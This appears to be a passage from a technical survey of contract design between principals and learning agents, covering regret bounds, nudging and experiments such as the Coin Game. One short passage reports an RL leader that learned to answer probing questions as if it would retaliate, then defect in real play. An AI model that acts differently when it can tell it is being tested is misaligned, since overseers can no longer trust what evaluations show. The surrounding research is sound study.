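Wu, Ma and colleagues look for bonuses that still work after any small change in how the agent values them. With a budget of 1.1, the principal can offer the full amount, and the agent will take the desired path even if it undervalues the bonus by up to 0.1. They prove that bonuses with such a margin exist whenever the principal can reach its best payoff without using the whole budget, and they find them with a mixed integer program. The margin also limits the principal's loss if the agent sometimes chooses a slightly worse policy.

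Recent work extends the problem, but the general case remains hard. *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* (2025) shows that finding the best commitment is NP-hard in a broader class of games, even when policies are restricted to Markov ones. Its algorithm solves a mixed integer program at each stage. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies a principal that makes side payments to several agents, each planning independently in its own MDP. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) replaces the shared budget with a bound on the reward for each answer of a language model.

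*The Design of Optimal Dependency and Rewards* studies a principal that spreads a fixed budget over two periods. The principal should promise the whole budget to an agent that performs in both. It may also reward an agent that performs only in the second period, but increasing that reward gives the agent a reason to wait.

The strictest budget limit caps total payments in every possible sequence, not just on average. Feldman and colleagues impose this limit in their model of hiring workers in sequence, where finding the best adaptive plan is NP-hard even with only two workers or only two outcomes. With *n* workers and enough actions and outcomes, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than a fraction 1/*n* of the best value unless P = NP. Their approximation algorithm fixes the contracts and the order of the workers in advance, and adapts only by skipping workers according to how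 much of the budget remains.

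## Learning the contract and the behaviour in turns

When a principal and an agent both have to learn, they can take turns, with one keeping its policy fixed while the other improves. Ivanov and colleagues build a learning method on this idea and prove that, in tasks with a finite number of steps, it reaches the subgame-perfect equilibrium, the solution in which the principal makes no threats it would be unwilling to carry out.

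### The meta-algorithm

The method starts with arbitrary contracts, such as paying nothing in any state, and repeats two steps until the contracts stop changing:

1. Fix the contracts and solve the agent's MDP. This gives the agent's best action in each state for every contract the principal could offer there, on the assumption that the principal keeps to its current contracts in later states.
2. Fix the agent's responses and solve the principal's MDP. This gives a new contract for each state.

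Ivanov and colleagues call this a meta-algorithm because any method for solving an MDP can carry out the two steps.

Suppose the agent performs the task in the running example twice, and the principal starts with the best contracts it could commit to, which pay a bonus of 0.9 at the first step, then 1 after a success and 0 after a failure. In the first round, the agent expects a rent of 0.1 after a success and none after a failure, so it will work at the first step for 0.9. At the second step, it will work for any bonus of at least 1. The principal takes these responses as given and raises the bonus after a failure to 1, because it expects to earn 0.5 there if the agent works and 0.156 if it doesn't. The principal now expects 0.9 × (14/9 − 0.9) + 0.5 = 1.09 in total, which is more than any plan can earn.

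In the second round, the agent expects the same rent after either outcome and requires a bonus of 1 at the first step. The principal offers it and expects 1.0, and further rounds change nothing. The estimate of 1.09 was too high because the principal had withdrawn its threat but still assumed the agent would act as if the threat remained.

### Why a finite task needs at most T+1 rounds

Let the time steps run from 0 to T. No step follows T, so the agent's response to a contract at T does not depend on any other contract. The first round therefore finds the correct responses at step T, and the principal's best contracts against them are the equilibrium contracts at that step.

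In the second round, the agent's responses at step T−1 are also correct, because they are based on the equilibrium contracts for step T. The principal's new contracts at step T−1 are then correct. Each further round makes the contracts correct for one earlier step, so all the contracts are correct after at most T+1 rounds.

The proof requires that the agent sees the contract before it acts and has a response to every possible contract. It also assumes that no state occurs at two different time steps, which the modeller can ensure by including the time in the state. The proof uses no other property of contracts, so it covers any finite game in which one player moves first at each step and the other sees the move.

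The method amounts to backward induction, except that it updates every state in every round and doesn't need to know which states come last. This wastes some computation but lets the two parties learn by trial and error.

If the principal can see the agent's actions and starts by paying nothing, one round is enough, even in a task without a last step. The cheapest bonuses then leave the agent as well off in every state as it was without them, so its first responses remain correct.

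### Progress before the last round

After *i* rounds, the contracts for the last *i* steps are correct. Ivanov and colleagues make the stronger claim that each round applies a contraction to the principal's Q-function in the sup-norm. A contraction reduces the distance between any two inputs by at least a fixed percentage, and the sup-norm distance between two Q-functions is their largest difference in any entry. If the claim were true, every round would bring the principal's estimates closer to their equilibrium values.

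The running example contradicts this. Suppose the principal starts with the equilibrium Q-function, except that after a failure it overrates paying nothing by 0.18 and underrates every bonus of 1 or more by 0.18. The correct values are 0.156 for paying nothing and 0.5 for paying 1, so these errors are just large enough to make the principal pay nothing. In the next round, the agent is therefore willing to work at the first step for 0.9, and the principal values that bonus at 1.09. The correct value is 0.566, because the agent would shirk at that bonus under the equilibrium contracts, so the largest error has grown from 0.18 to 0.52.

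Stopping early can also leave the principal worse off than when it started. The principal earns 1.056 with the committed contracts if the agent believes them, but only 0.566 with the contracts after the first round (0.9, 1 and 1).

The proof misuses a converse to Banach's theorem. Banach's theorem states that repeatedly applying a contraction leads to a single fixed point. Ivanov and colleagues argue from convergence to contraction instead, citing *A Converse to Banach's Fixed Point Theorem and its CLS Completeness* (Daskalakis, Tzamos and Zampetakis, 2017). The result in that paper applies only to continuous maps, and the principal's update is not continuous, since a tiny change in its Q-values can make it switch to a very different contract. The result also guarantees a contraction only under some measure of distance, which need not be the sup-norm. Daskalakis and colleagues discuss the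 example of the power method, a standard way to find a matrix's main eigenvector, which converges although it is not a contraction in any of the usual norms. The guarantee of T+1 rounds does not depend on the contraction claim.

### Tasks without a last step

When the principal cannot see the actions and the task has no last step, the method may never converge. Ivanov and colleagues give an example with two states. The agent stays in its current state with probability 0.9 if it is idle and moves to the other state with probability 0.9 if it makes an effort. Effort costs 1 in the first state and 2 in the second. The principal earns 1.5 whenever the state changes, and both parties discount future rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step.

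The principal starts by paying nothing. An agent that expects no later payments would make an effort in the first state for a bonus of 1 / 0.8 = 1.25, so the principal offers this bonus for leaving that state. Effort in the second state would require a bonus of 2.5, which is too expensive.

In the next round, the agent finds the first state more attractive than before, because even an idle agent leaves it one time in ten and collects the bonus. The first state is now worth 0.85 to the agent and the second 0.40. Moving on costs it part of this difference, so it would make an effort only for a bonus of 1.65. The principal earns just 1.5 from the move and goes back to paying nothing. A bonus of 1.25 then looks sufficient again, and the cycle repeats forever. (The principal's values that Ivanov and colleagues report fit a reward of 2 for leaving the second state, not 1.5, but the cycle occurs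 with either.)

The cycle arises partly because this example has no equilibrium with a deterministic contract that stays the same over time. If the agent expects no bonus, the principal wants to offer one, and if the agent expects a bonus, inducing effort costs the principal too much. There is an equilibrium in which the principal randomises, offering a bonus of 4/3 in the first state about 19% of the time, but the meta-algorithm considers only deterministic contracts.

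### Learning with two Q-functions

When the parties do not know the odds, they can use Q-learning for both steps of the meta-algorithm. But the principal can choose among infinitely many contracts, and the agent needs a response to each. Ivanov and colleagues avoid this problem by giving each party a Q-function with only one entry per state and action.

The agent learns a truncated Q-function Q̄(s, a), which is everything it expects from action *a* except the immediate payment. When the principal offers contract *b*, the agent adds the expected payment:

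> Q(s, b, a) = Σₒ p(o | s, a) b(o) + Q̄(s, a).

At the first step of the running example, Q̄ under the equilibrium contracts is −0.8 + 0.1 = −0.7 for effort and 0.1 for shirking. With a bonus of *b*, the agent expects 0.9*b* − 0.7 from effort and 0.1*b* + 0.1 from shirking, so it chooses effort when *b* is at least 1.

The principal learns a Q-function over the actions it could recommend. The value q(s, a) is the most the principal can earn from state *s* onward if it induces action *a* now. In the example, this is 1.0 for effort and 0.656 for shirking, so the principal recommends effort. It then computes payments that induce the recommended action, using the same linear program as in the one-step problem but with Q̄(s, a) in place of −c(a) for every action.

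In large tasks, neural networks approximate the two Q-functions. During training, the principal usually recommends the action to which its network assigns the highest value, and sometimes a random one. The agent takes that action, and both networks learn from the costs, rewards and payments that follow. If the outcome probabilities are unknown, another network can learn to predict them.

The linear program requires the agent's Q̄, so the principal must have access to the agent's estimates during training. This is easy in a simulation but unlikely when the agent belongs to somebody else. Ivanov and colleagues therefore validate the learned contracts separately from training, using an agent whose workings the principal cannot see. They also suggest, but do not test, a neural network that would learn the payments directly. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* avoids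 the linear program by restricting the principal to linear contracts. Both sides then learn by policy gradients, gradually adjusting their policies toward higher expected reward.

### Small errors and small extra payments

If the principal pays slightly too little, the agent switches actions. This happens with the bonus of 0.95 in the one-step example, where the principal earns only 0.061. Paying slightly too much does much less harm. If the principal estimates the cost of effort at 0.81 instead of 0.8, it offers a bonus of 1.0125 and earns 0.489, only 0.011 less than the optimum.

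Ivanov and colleagues therefore propose nudging, or paying slightly more than seems necessary. The principal adds a margin to the right-hand side of each incentive constraint, so the recommended action must be worth more to the agent than any other action by at least that margin.

The size of the margin depends on how errors build up. Suppose the agent's Q-function is off by at most εₜ because of imperfect learning at step *t*, and the principal's by at most δₜ. Errors at later steps also affect earlier ones, so the total errors at step *t* are at most

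> Eₜ = Σₖ₌ₜ,…,T γᵏ⁻ᵗ εₖ for the agent and Dₜ = Σₖ₌ₜ,…,T γᵏ⁻ᵗ δₖ for the principal.

The principal might overrate the recommended action by Eₜ from the agent's point of view and underrate another by the same amount. A margin of 2Eₜ covers both errors. The principal's payoff against an agent that responds perfectly is then at least

> optimum − 2D₀ − (2/d) Σₜ γᵗ Eₜ,

where *d* measures how easily the principal can tell the actions apart. For each action, the principal finds the outcome that best distinguishes it from the others, and *d* is the smallest resulting difference in probability. In the running example, *d* is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

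The bound becomes loose in long tasks because the agent's error at each step also counts at every earlier step. If the agent performs the running example ten times without discounting, and all the errors εₜ and δₜ are 0.01, the principal could lose up to 1.575 of its equilibrium payoff of 5. Longer training reduces the error of Q-learning, but only roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of updates, so halving the error takes about four times as many updates.

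The bound also requires that each action make some outcome more likely than any other action does. Having at least as many outcomes as actions doesn't ensure this, although Ivanov and colleagues state that it does. If one action's outcome probabilities are halfway between those of two others, *d* is zero and the bound gives no guarantee.

Instead of nudging, the principal can give the agent a small share of the principal's profit, as Bollini and colleagues do to repair approximate plans. This method does not depend on *d*. For a single step with rewards between 0 and 1, Bacchiocchi and colleagues show that it limits the principal's loss to 2√δ − δ when the agent may take any action within δ of its best one. In some cases with many actions, the principal can do hardly any better. For δ = 0.01, the limit is 0.19. Nudging limits the loss to δ/d, so for the same δ its guarantee is better when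 *d* is above about 0.05.

An agent may also deviate because its beliefs about the task differ from the principal's. In *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026), the two have different transition models, and the principal must infer the agent's model to design contracts. If the agent in the running example believed that effort succeeds 80% of the time instead of 90%, it would need a bonus of 0.8 / 0.7, or about 1.14, to exert effort. More training would not correct the principal's offer if the principal kept assuming that the agent shared its odds.

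### Tests on random trees

Ivanov and colleagues tested the learning version on tasks small enough to solve exactly. Each task is a ten-stage project, modelled as a binary tree with 1,023 states. At each stage, the agent chooses between a free action, which leads to a bad outcome with probability 0.9, and costly effort, which leads to a good outcome with probability 0.9. The two outcomes lead to different branches. The cost of effort averages 0.25 and the value of a good outcome averages 0.5, and both vary randomly from state to state. In equilibrium, the principal induces effort in about 60% of the states.

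The experiment used three such trees, with five training runs on each. Throughout training, Ivanov and colleagues paired the current contracts with an agent that responded perfectly. By the end, the principal's payoff was within 1–2% of its equilibrium value without nudging, although the principal recommended the equilibrium action in only about 90% of the states. The agent's payoff was slightly above or below its equilibrium value.

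Ivanov and colleagues suggest that the wrong recommendations were mostly in states that the agent rarely reaches or where the choice matters little. The tree's outcome probabilities support the first explanation. Whatever the agent does, one outcome in each state has probability 0.9. Of the 512 states at the last stage, the ten that require at most one unlikely outcome account for 77% of visits to that stage.

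The high payoff is still surprising, since underpaying the agent even slightly should make it switch actions. Ivanov and colleagues report how often the principal recommended the right action, but not how often the perfect agent followed the recommendation. They also updated both networks at the same time to speed up learning, so the experiment does not test strict turn-taking. It shows that this faster variant can work in small tasks where the principal has access to the agent's estimates during training.

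### Why the same procedure fails to learn threats

Gerstgrasser and Parkes (2022), in *Oracles & Followers*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They study a leader that wants to learn the best commitment, and prove that standard reinforcement learning can fail if the follower immediately adopts its best response to the leader's current policy. Their example is a variant of the repeated prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs in each round:

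| Leader's payoff, with the follower's in brackets | Follower cooperates | Follower defects |
|---|---|---|
| Leader cooperates | 0 (−1) | −2 (0) |
| Leader defects | −1 (−3) | −3 (−2) |

In each round, the leader gets 1 more by cooperating and the follower gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does. The leader's best commitment is tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the follower's previous move. A follower that defects gains 1 immediately but loses 2 in the next round, so it cooperates, and the leader gets 0 in every round.

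A leader that learns from individual moves cannot discover this. While it plays tit-for-tat, the follower never defects, so the leader never carries out its threat and learns nothing about it. Under every other policy, the follower always defects. The leader then gets −2 in a round if it cooperates and −3 if it retaliates, so it learns to cooperate after every defection and ends up with −2 in every round. Gerstgrasser and Parkes prove this for basic Q-learning, whatever the learning rate, and for a simple policy-gradient method.

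The result is compatible with that of Ivanov and colleagues because the two papers define success differently. A leader that always cooperates against a follower that always defects has failed to find the best commitment but has found a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The proof of the T+1 rounds doesn't cover the prisoner's dilemma, where both players move at once, but the learner abandons its threat for the same reason as the principal in the running example. After a failure, the principal earns more by offering a new bonus than by withholding it. The threat helps the principal at the first step, and only by changing the agent's policy, so the principal's experience after a failure gives it no reason to withhold the bonus. A lack of experience with failure doesn't explain this, since the agent fails one time in ten even when it works.

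Gerstgrasser and Parkes also show how a leader can learn to commit. Before each game, the follower asks the leader what it would do in situations such as a defection, and works out its best response from the answers. The leader receives no reward while answering, but the learning algorithm treats the answers as the first moves of the game, so an answer of "retaliate" gets credit for the cooperation that follows. In the running example, the principal would answer that it pays nothing after a failure, the agent would accept a first bonus of 0.9, and the answer would get credit for the total of 1.056.

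The leader must not be able to tell questions from real play. When Gerstgrasser and Parkes gave it a signal that revealed the difference, it learned to answer questions as if it played tit-for-tat and then defect in the real game.

One method first trained a single follower against many random leaders, giving it each leader's answers, so that it did not need a new follower for every change in the leader's policy. On twelve standard two-player games with ten rounds each, the leader then learned the best commitment in about 50,000 steps, compared with 1.28 billion reported for an earlier method. The approach also worked in a modified version of the video game *Space Invaders*, in which one player receives bullets that are worth far more to the other. Whichever player could commit to its prices captured almost all the gains from trade.

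In the twelve games, the follower could learn the leader's whole policy by asking about five situations. The trees of Ivanov and colleagues have 1,023 states, and asking about the contract in each one would take about a hundred times as long as playing through the ten stages. Asking is therefore practical mainly when a few answers are enough to describe the whole policy.

A principal can instead choose a complete set of contracts, let the agents adapt to it, and judge the set by the total result. Gerstgrasser and Parkes found that evolutionary strategies, which work this way, can learn a commitment even without the questions. Molina Concha, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also search over whole contracts and evaluate them with reinforcement learning agents. They use Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new candidate for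 the information it is expected to provide, so the principal tests fewer contracts.

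## Learning contracts in an unknown environment

A principal that learns while the work goes on bears the real consequences of every contract it tries, whereas a bad contract in a simulation wastes only computing time. The principal may not know how likely each outcome is, what the outcomes are worth to it, what the actions cost the agent, or what the agent believes about the task.

The usual measure of such learning is regret, the total shortfall against the best contract the principal could have used with full knowledge. If the parties repeat the task T times and the principal uses contract xₜ in repetition *t*, then

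> Regret(T) = Σₜ [V* − V(xₜ)],

where V(x) is the principal's expected payoff when the agent responds to contract *x*, and V* is the highest such payoff. Over a million repetitions, a regret of √T is 1,000 and a regret of T^(2/3) is 10,000, ignoring constants.

### The point at which the agent switches

In the one-step running example, the agent switches from shirking to working when the bonus reaches 1. The principal loses most of the profit if it pays slightly less than this, whereas slightly overpaying costs it little. Dütting and colleagues describe the same pattern for contracts that pay a fixed share of the proceeds.

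Many learning methods assume that similar choices have similar results, but here a tiny change in the bonus can change the agent's action. The principal therefore has to locate the switching point, the smallest bonus that makes the agent work. If it sees the agent's action after each trial, it can do so by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. Suppose it knows only that the switching point lies between 0 and 14/9. It offers 0.78 and the agent shirks, then 1.17 and the agent works, then 0.97 and the agent shirks again. After 20 offers, it knows the switching point to within 0.0000015. It loses at most 0.5 per offer compared with the best bonus, so it loses less than 10 over the whole search. Overpaying by the remaining error adds at most about 1.3 over a million repetitions.

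### Separating the search from the choice of action

Wu and colleagues build a general method on this idea. With more than two outcomes, a contract has several payments, and the agent is indifferent between actions *a* and *a′* along a whole boundary:

> Σₒ [p(o | a) − p(o | a′)] b(o) = c(a) − c(a′).

These boundaries divide the possible contracts into regions, one for each action the agent might take. The principal first locates the boundaries to within a margin ε. It then treats the profit from each action as unknown and favours actions it has tried less often, in case they are more profitable than they have appeared so far. To induce the chosen action, it uses the cheapest contract that lies safely inside that action's region. The margin serves the same purpose as the extra payment in nudging.

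For a single step, the regret after the search is on the order of

> η√T + Tε/λ,

where η is the largest payment allowed. The number λ measures how easily the principal can tell the actions apart, like *d* in the bound for nudging, but it compares the probabilities of sets of outcomes instead of single outcomes. The first term is the cost of learning which action is best, and the second is the cost of paying the margin every time. If a search to within ε takes about 1/ε repetitions, the principal can spend √T repetitions on it and reduce the margin to 1/√T. The total regret is then also on the order of √T.

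In this model, the principal sees the agent's action at the end of each step, after it has paid. Wu and colleagues obtain the following rates, ignoring constants and logarithms:

| Payments can depend on the action | Agent plans over several steps | Principal knows the agent's costs | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | √T |
| No | No | No | T^(2/3) |
| No | No | Yes | √T |
| No | Yes | Yes | √T |

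The rate in the second row is worse because, to estimate the odds for each action, the principal induces all of them, including the bad ones, about T^(2/3) times. For each action, it must already know a contract that induces it. The estimates are off by about T^(−1/3), which adds another T^(2/3) to the loss over the remaining repetitions. A principal that knows the costs can instead work out the differences in odds from the position of the boundary, so it rarely has to induce a bad action.

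The principal cannot infer both the agent's costs and the probabilities of success from the boundary alone. In the running example, effort costs 0.8 and raises the probability of success from 0.1 to 0.9. If effort instead cost 0.4 and raised the probability from 0.5 to 0.9, the smallest sufficient bonus would still be 1, but the agent's rent would be 0.5 instead of 0.1. In a longer task, the principal needs to know this rent to set the payments at earlier steps.

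The table does not cover agents that plan over several steps and have unknown costs. The principal could treat each of the agent's policies as a single action and achieve T^(2/3) regret, but the number of policies grows exponentially with the length of the task.

### Data or computation

When a task has several steps, the principal searches one state and step at a time and keeps the later contracts fixed, so the agent's later behaviour does not change. The principal adds a large payment at that state to make the agent visit it. In a task with ten steps, ten states and three actions, where the agent can reach the least accessible state with a probability of 0.1, the added payment is 200 times the agent's highest cost per step. The search then takes on the order of 60 million repetitions, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This number grows only logarithmically with T, so it doesn't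 affect the rate in the table, but the rate is informative only when T is enormous.

Wu and colleagues offer two ways to choose contracts after the search. The principal can compare all the agent's policies, which keeps regret low but takes exponential computing time. It can instead work backwards with their dynamic program, adding a margin at every step. This is fast, but the regret bound contains the factor (1/λ)^(H−1) for a task of H steps. With ten steps, the factor is 512 if λ is 0.5 and a billion if λ is 0.1. The errors presumably multiply because a margin at one step changes the agent's rent there, and therefore its incentives one step earlier. Whether a single method can use both data and computation efficiently is an open question.

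Comparing all policies finds the best Markov commitment, while the fast method, working backwards, finds only the subgame-perfect equilibrium. Its √T bound therefore holds only relative to that equilibrium.

Both methods also assume that the agent knows the environment and responds to each contract as if it took part only once. Each action's region must fill at least a fixed share of the possible contracts, or a random search could miss it, and the costs of any two actions must differ by a minimum amount. Every state must also have some minimum chance of coming next, whatever the current state and action. The ten-stage trees on which Ivanov and colleagues tested their learning method violate this condition, because each state leads to only two others.

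### When the actions stay hidden

If the principal never sees the actions, it has to infer them from the outcomes. This is easy in the running example, where the principal can offer each bonus five times and conclude that the agent works if at least three attempts succeed. This rule is wrong less than 1% of the time. The inference is harder when effort barely changes the odds of success.

*Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions* (Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli, 2026) studies an agent that either works or shirks. The principal knows the probability of every outcome but not the agent's cost of effort. Using a noisy version of the halving search with a safety margin, the principal keeps its regret on the order of √T, regardless of the number of outcomes. If a different agent may arrive each time, the best possible rate is T^(2/3).

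When the agent may have many actions about which the principal knows nothing, the best possible rate gets much worse as the number of outcomes grows. *Minimax-Optimal Online Contract Design with Unrestricted Bounded Contracts* (Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhong, 2026) proves that with *m* outcomes and T repetitions, this rate is T^(m/(m+1)), up to logarithmic factors. For a million repetitions, T^(m/(m+1)) is 10,000 with two outcomes, about 32,000 with three and about 285,000 with ten.

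In their hardest cases, the agent takes one particular action only under contracts in a small region, where the principal earns about ε more than elsewhere. This region could be in about ε^(−(m−1)) places, and the principal must try each about 1/ε² times to notice the difference, so the whole search takes about ε^(−(m+1)) repetitions. If ε is about T^(−1/(m+1)), the principal runs out of repetitions before it finds the region and loses about Tε = T^(m/(m+1)).

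These results cover a single step, but they suggest that Wu and colleagues gain a lot by revealing the actions. Their model counts each possible next state as an outcome, so *m* could easily be in the hundreds. The comparison is inexact because the hardest cases in Ai and colleagues' work require a very large number of actions.

### An agent with the wrong model

A principal that knows the true odds may still not know which odds the agent believes in. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* adapts the least-payment contract to this case. If P gives the true odds and P̂ the agent's beliefs, the principal's problem in each state *s* is to

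> minimise Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) b(s′)
>
> subject to Σₛ′ P̂(s′ | s, a) [b(s′) + U(s′)] − c(s, a) ≥ Σₛ′ P̂(s′ | s, a′) [b(s′) + U(s′)] − c(s, a′) for every other action a′,
>
> and b(s′) ≥ 0 for every next state s′.

Here U(s′) is what the agent believes it will gain from s′ onward. The agent chooses based on its beliefs, but what the principal pays depends on the true probabilities.

The more an agent believes effort improves its chance of success, the less the principal has to pay to motivate it. If the agent in the one-step running example believes that effort always succeeds and shirking always fails, it will work for a bonus of 0.8 and expect to break even. Effort actually succeeds nine times in ten, so the agent receives 0.72 on average and loses 0.08. The principal earns 0.68, which is more than the 0.6 that effort is worth to the two parties together.

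The paper reports a similar result for 20 random tasks with five states, three actions and three steps. Rewards and costs were between 0 and 1, and no payment could exceed 2. When the agent's beliefs differed from the true odds, the principal promised larger payments than when they matched, but it paid less on average and earned more. The agent gained less than it expected.

The transition models were random, so nothing made the agents optimistic in advance. The pattern probably comes from the contract itself. The linear program favours payments for outcomes whose probability the agent overestimates, because these motivate the agent at little expected cost to the principal. Without the payment limit of 2, the principal could promise a huge sum for an event that the agent thinks possible but that never happens.

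The participation constraint doesn't protect such an agent, because the agent judges the contract by its own beliefs, and the principal profits from leaving those beliefs uncorrected. A rule that pay must cover the agent's costs under the true odds would help, and would raise the 0.8 bonus in the earlier example to 0.889. An agent that repeats the task should eventually notice that its pay falls short, but in these experiments its beliefs never change.

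The principal has to learn what the agent believes. It starts with a list of models the agent might believe and considers them equally likely. In each repetition, it draws one model at random according to the current probabilities, offers the contracts that would be best if the agent believed that model, and watches what the agent does. It then raises the probability of the models that predicted the agent's actions and lowers that of the others. Only the actions are evidence of the agent's beliefs, because the true odds determine which states follow.

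With 300 candidate models and 200 repetitions of a three-step task, the principal identified the right model if it was among them. In one-step tasks it sometimes failed, because the agent rarely visited some states. If the right model was missing, the probabilities did not settle on any candidate. Even small errors about the agent's beliefs sometimes greatly reduced the principal's payoff, as expected when an agent can switch actions abruptly.

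This learning method has no proven bound on regret, and the principal must know the agent's costs and see its actions. The reported regret is also hard to interpret, because the paper counts any difference from its benchmark as regret, even a gain. It does this because some contracts based on a wrong model earned more than the benchmark, which couldn't happen if the benchmark were a true optimum. The benchmark is computed by working backwards, so it may miss profitable threats.

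### Agents that mislead the principal

An agent that deals with the same principal repeatedly can gain by distorting what the principal learns. In the halving search, it could shirk at every bonus below 1.25, even though a bonus of 1 is enough to make effort worthwhile. It would lose at most 0.2 per offer during the search and afterwards earn 0.325 per repetition instead of 0.1.

Wu, Zhong and Yang (2025), in *Learning to Lead*, propose a defence. In each round of their model, the agent learns some private information and reports it, truthfully or not. The principal responds according to a rule it has announced, and the agent then takes a hidden action. The principal sees only the reports and its own rewards. The agent knows everything, including the principal's learning algorithm, but it discounts future rewards by a factor γ per round.

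The defence is to wait ℓ rounds before using any new observation. A lie today then pays off only after ℓ rounds, when a discounting agent cares little about the gain. If no reward exceeds B in size, the agent will sacrifice at most

> 2Bγ^ℓ / (1 − γ)

in the current round to influence the principal. With B = 1 and γ = 0.9, a delay of 73 rounds brings this below 0.01. A more patient agent with γ = 0.99 requires 986 rounds, and against an agent that does not discount at all, the defence fails.

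Once the agent behaves almost as if only the current round mattered, the principal can learn the agent's preferences from its reports, again with a kind of halving search. The principal then picks the rule that looks best under optimistic estimates of its own reward, but leaves a safety margin in the agent's incentives. The delay needs to grow only logarithmically with T, so the regret is still about √T. Regret is measured against what a fully informed principal could earn from an agent that cares only about the current round.

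The proof covers separate rounds, not an MDP. In a longer task, the agent's action affects the next state immediately, however the principal uses its data. The principal could presumably wait between whole repetitions of the task instead.

### A principal and an agent that both learn

The agent may also have to learn the task. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) studies a principal and an agent that learn in the same MDP. The principal sees the agent's actions and pays for them directly, so the smallest sufficient payment for an action is the difference between two of the agent's Q-values, as in STAR, the method for trees.

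A learning agent makes mistakes, so a single response reveals little. The principal therefore keeps each trial payment fixed for a batch of about T^α repetitions and checks whether the agent usually takes the action. It halves the range of possible payments after each batch until its error is about T^(−β). In a second phase, it uses these payments to steer the agent while it learns which actions are best. If the agent's own regret grows like T^κ and that of the principal's learning algorithm like T^γ, where γ is now an exponent, Helou bounds the shortfall in the two parties' combined payoff by about

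> T^α + T^γ + T^κ.

The batches must be long enough for the agent to adapt, so α must exceed κ. For example, if the agent's regret grows like √T, the principal could choose α = 0.6.

The bound gives little information about the principal's profit, because payments cancel out of the combined payoff. With α = 0.6 and κ = 0.5, Helou's conditions require β < 0.3. Overpaying by T^(−β) in every repetition would then cost the principal more than T^0.7 in total.

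Another problem is that Helou defines the agent's regret relative to a policy that is best for it without payments. An agent that ignores every payment and keeps to that policy has no regret, so the condition does not ensure that payments influence it. The proof needs a comparison with the best policy given the payments.

In Helou's simulation, an agent uses Q-learning to learn to reach a goal. It can take a fast route that pollutes, a slower one that pollutes less, or a costly detour that reduces pollution. Pollution harms only the principal. Without payments, the agent mostly took the fast route. A fixed subsidy for the detour, the same in every state, reduced pollution and raised the combined payoff of principal and agent. The simulation did not test the two-phase method.

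## Do trained agents respond to payments as the theory assumes?

The theory assumes that an agent takes its best action under any contract. Some researchers test this by training an agent on rewards that include the payments, which shows whether it learns the best response. Others describe the payments to a language model in its prompt. The model receives no payment, so these tests show only whether it acts on the description.

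### The Coin Game

Ivanov and colleagues trained agents with payments in the Coin Game, in which a red agent and a blue agent collect coins on a 7 × 7 grid for 50 steps. An agent earns 1 for each coin of its own colour and 0.2 for each coin of the other colour. The two agents earn the most in total when each collects only its own colour, but selfish agents collect both.

An outside principal recommends a move to each of two agents and pays each one according to what both do. It tries to maximise their combined reward from coins, and a unit of payment counts a tenth as much in its objective as a unit of that reward. The principal sees every move, so the experiment tests whether contracts can steer learners, but not whether contracts can overcome hidden action.

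The principal and the agents first learned together, using a version of the meta-algorithm. The combined reward rose to the level achieved by agents trained to cooperate fully, and the payments came to just over 30% of it. Ivanov and colleagues then trained two new agents from scratch, each learning independently. The combined reward and the payments stayed close to their earlier levels, and the agents followed the principal's recommendations in about 80–90% of states.

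A least-payment contract leaves the agent indifferent between the recommended move and its best alternative, so some deviations are expected. To see whether the agents gained by deviating, Ivanov and colleagues compared the agents' earnings with what they would have earned by following every recommendation. The ratio averaged about 1. A perfect agent might have found a more profitable deviation, but computing its policy is infeasible in a game of this size. On a smaller grid, the principal had to pay slightly more than the minimum to get good results.

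### Payments that work against any opponent

Two agents that learn at the same time can settle into a bad equilibrium even if a good one exists. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, each agent gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one cooperates, it gets −3 and the defector gets 0. Suppose a principal pays each agent 1 when both cooperate. Then neither gains by defecting alone, but if both are already defecting, they will continue, because the first to cooperate would drop from −2 to −3.

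The principal can solve this by also promising 1 to an agent that cooperates alone. Cooperating is then at least as good as defecting, whatever the other agent does. As long as both cooperate, the principal still pays 2 in total.

Ivanov and colleagues require their contracts to have this property and attribute the contracts' success with new agents to it. Each new agent faces an opponent whose behaviour keeps changing, so a recommendation that is best only against a cooperative opponent could fail early in training.

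They also tested a simpler rule that pays out a constant share of the combined reward. When it paid out the same share as their own contracts, the agents' combined reward was much lower. The rule pays too much in some states and too little in others, so the agents still take coins they should leave. A large enough constant share could still work, since at 100% each agent would value the other's coins as much as its own. The experiment therefore shows only that targeted payments are cheaper.

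### Contracts between agents

Agents can also pay one another. In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), one agent proposes a contract that any other agent can veto. In the prisoner's dilemma, the contract might make a defector pay the other agent 1.5. A lone defector then gets −1.5 instead of 0, and a lone cooperator gets −1.5 instead of −3, so cooperating is always better. Nobody pays anything when both cooperate, whereas the outside principal had to pay 2. The contract avoids that payment because it can fine an agent, which limited liability forbids.

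Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if one agent can propose any contract of this kind, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises the combined reward. The proposer keeps the whole gain, since it only has to leave the others as well off as they would be without a contract. The result can fail if several agents can propose contracts.

Experiments tested the idea in five games with two, four and eight agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents reached the best possible total in every case. Agents that could give each other rewards but not commit to doing so did much worse.

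Cleanup is a harder game in which agents eat apples that grow only if somebody cleans a nearby river. Cleaning earns no reward by itself, so a contract makes the other agents pay the cleaner for each piece of waste removed. With four or eight agents, ordinary reinforcement learning did not find good contracts, probably because a good contract looks worthless until the agents have learned to respond to it.

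Christoffersen and colleagues first trained agents on random contracts, then froze their behaviour in the game and trained them only to propose and accept contracts. In Cleanup, this method did at least as well as training a single controller to maximise the combined reward. But in a simple investment game, it did worse than ordinary learning, which benefited from concentrating early on promising contracts.

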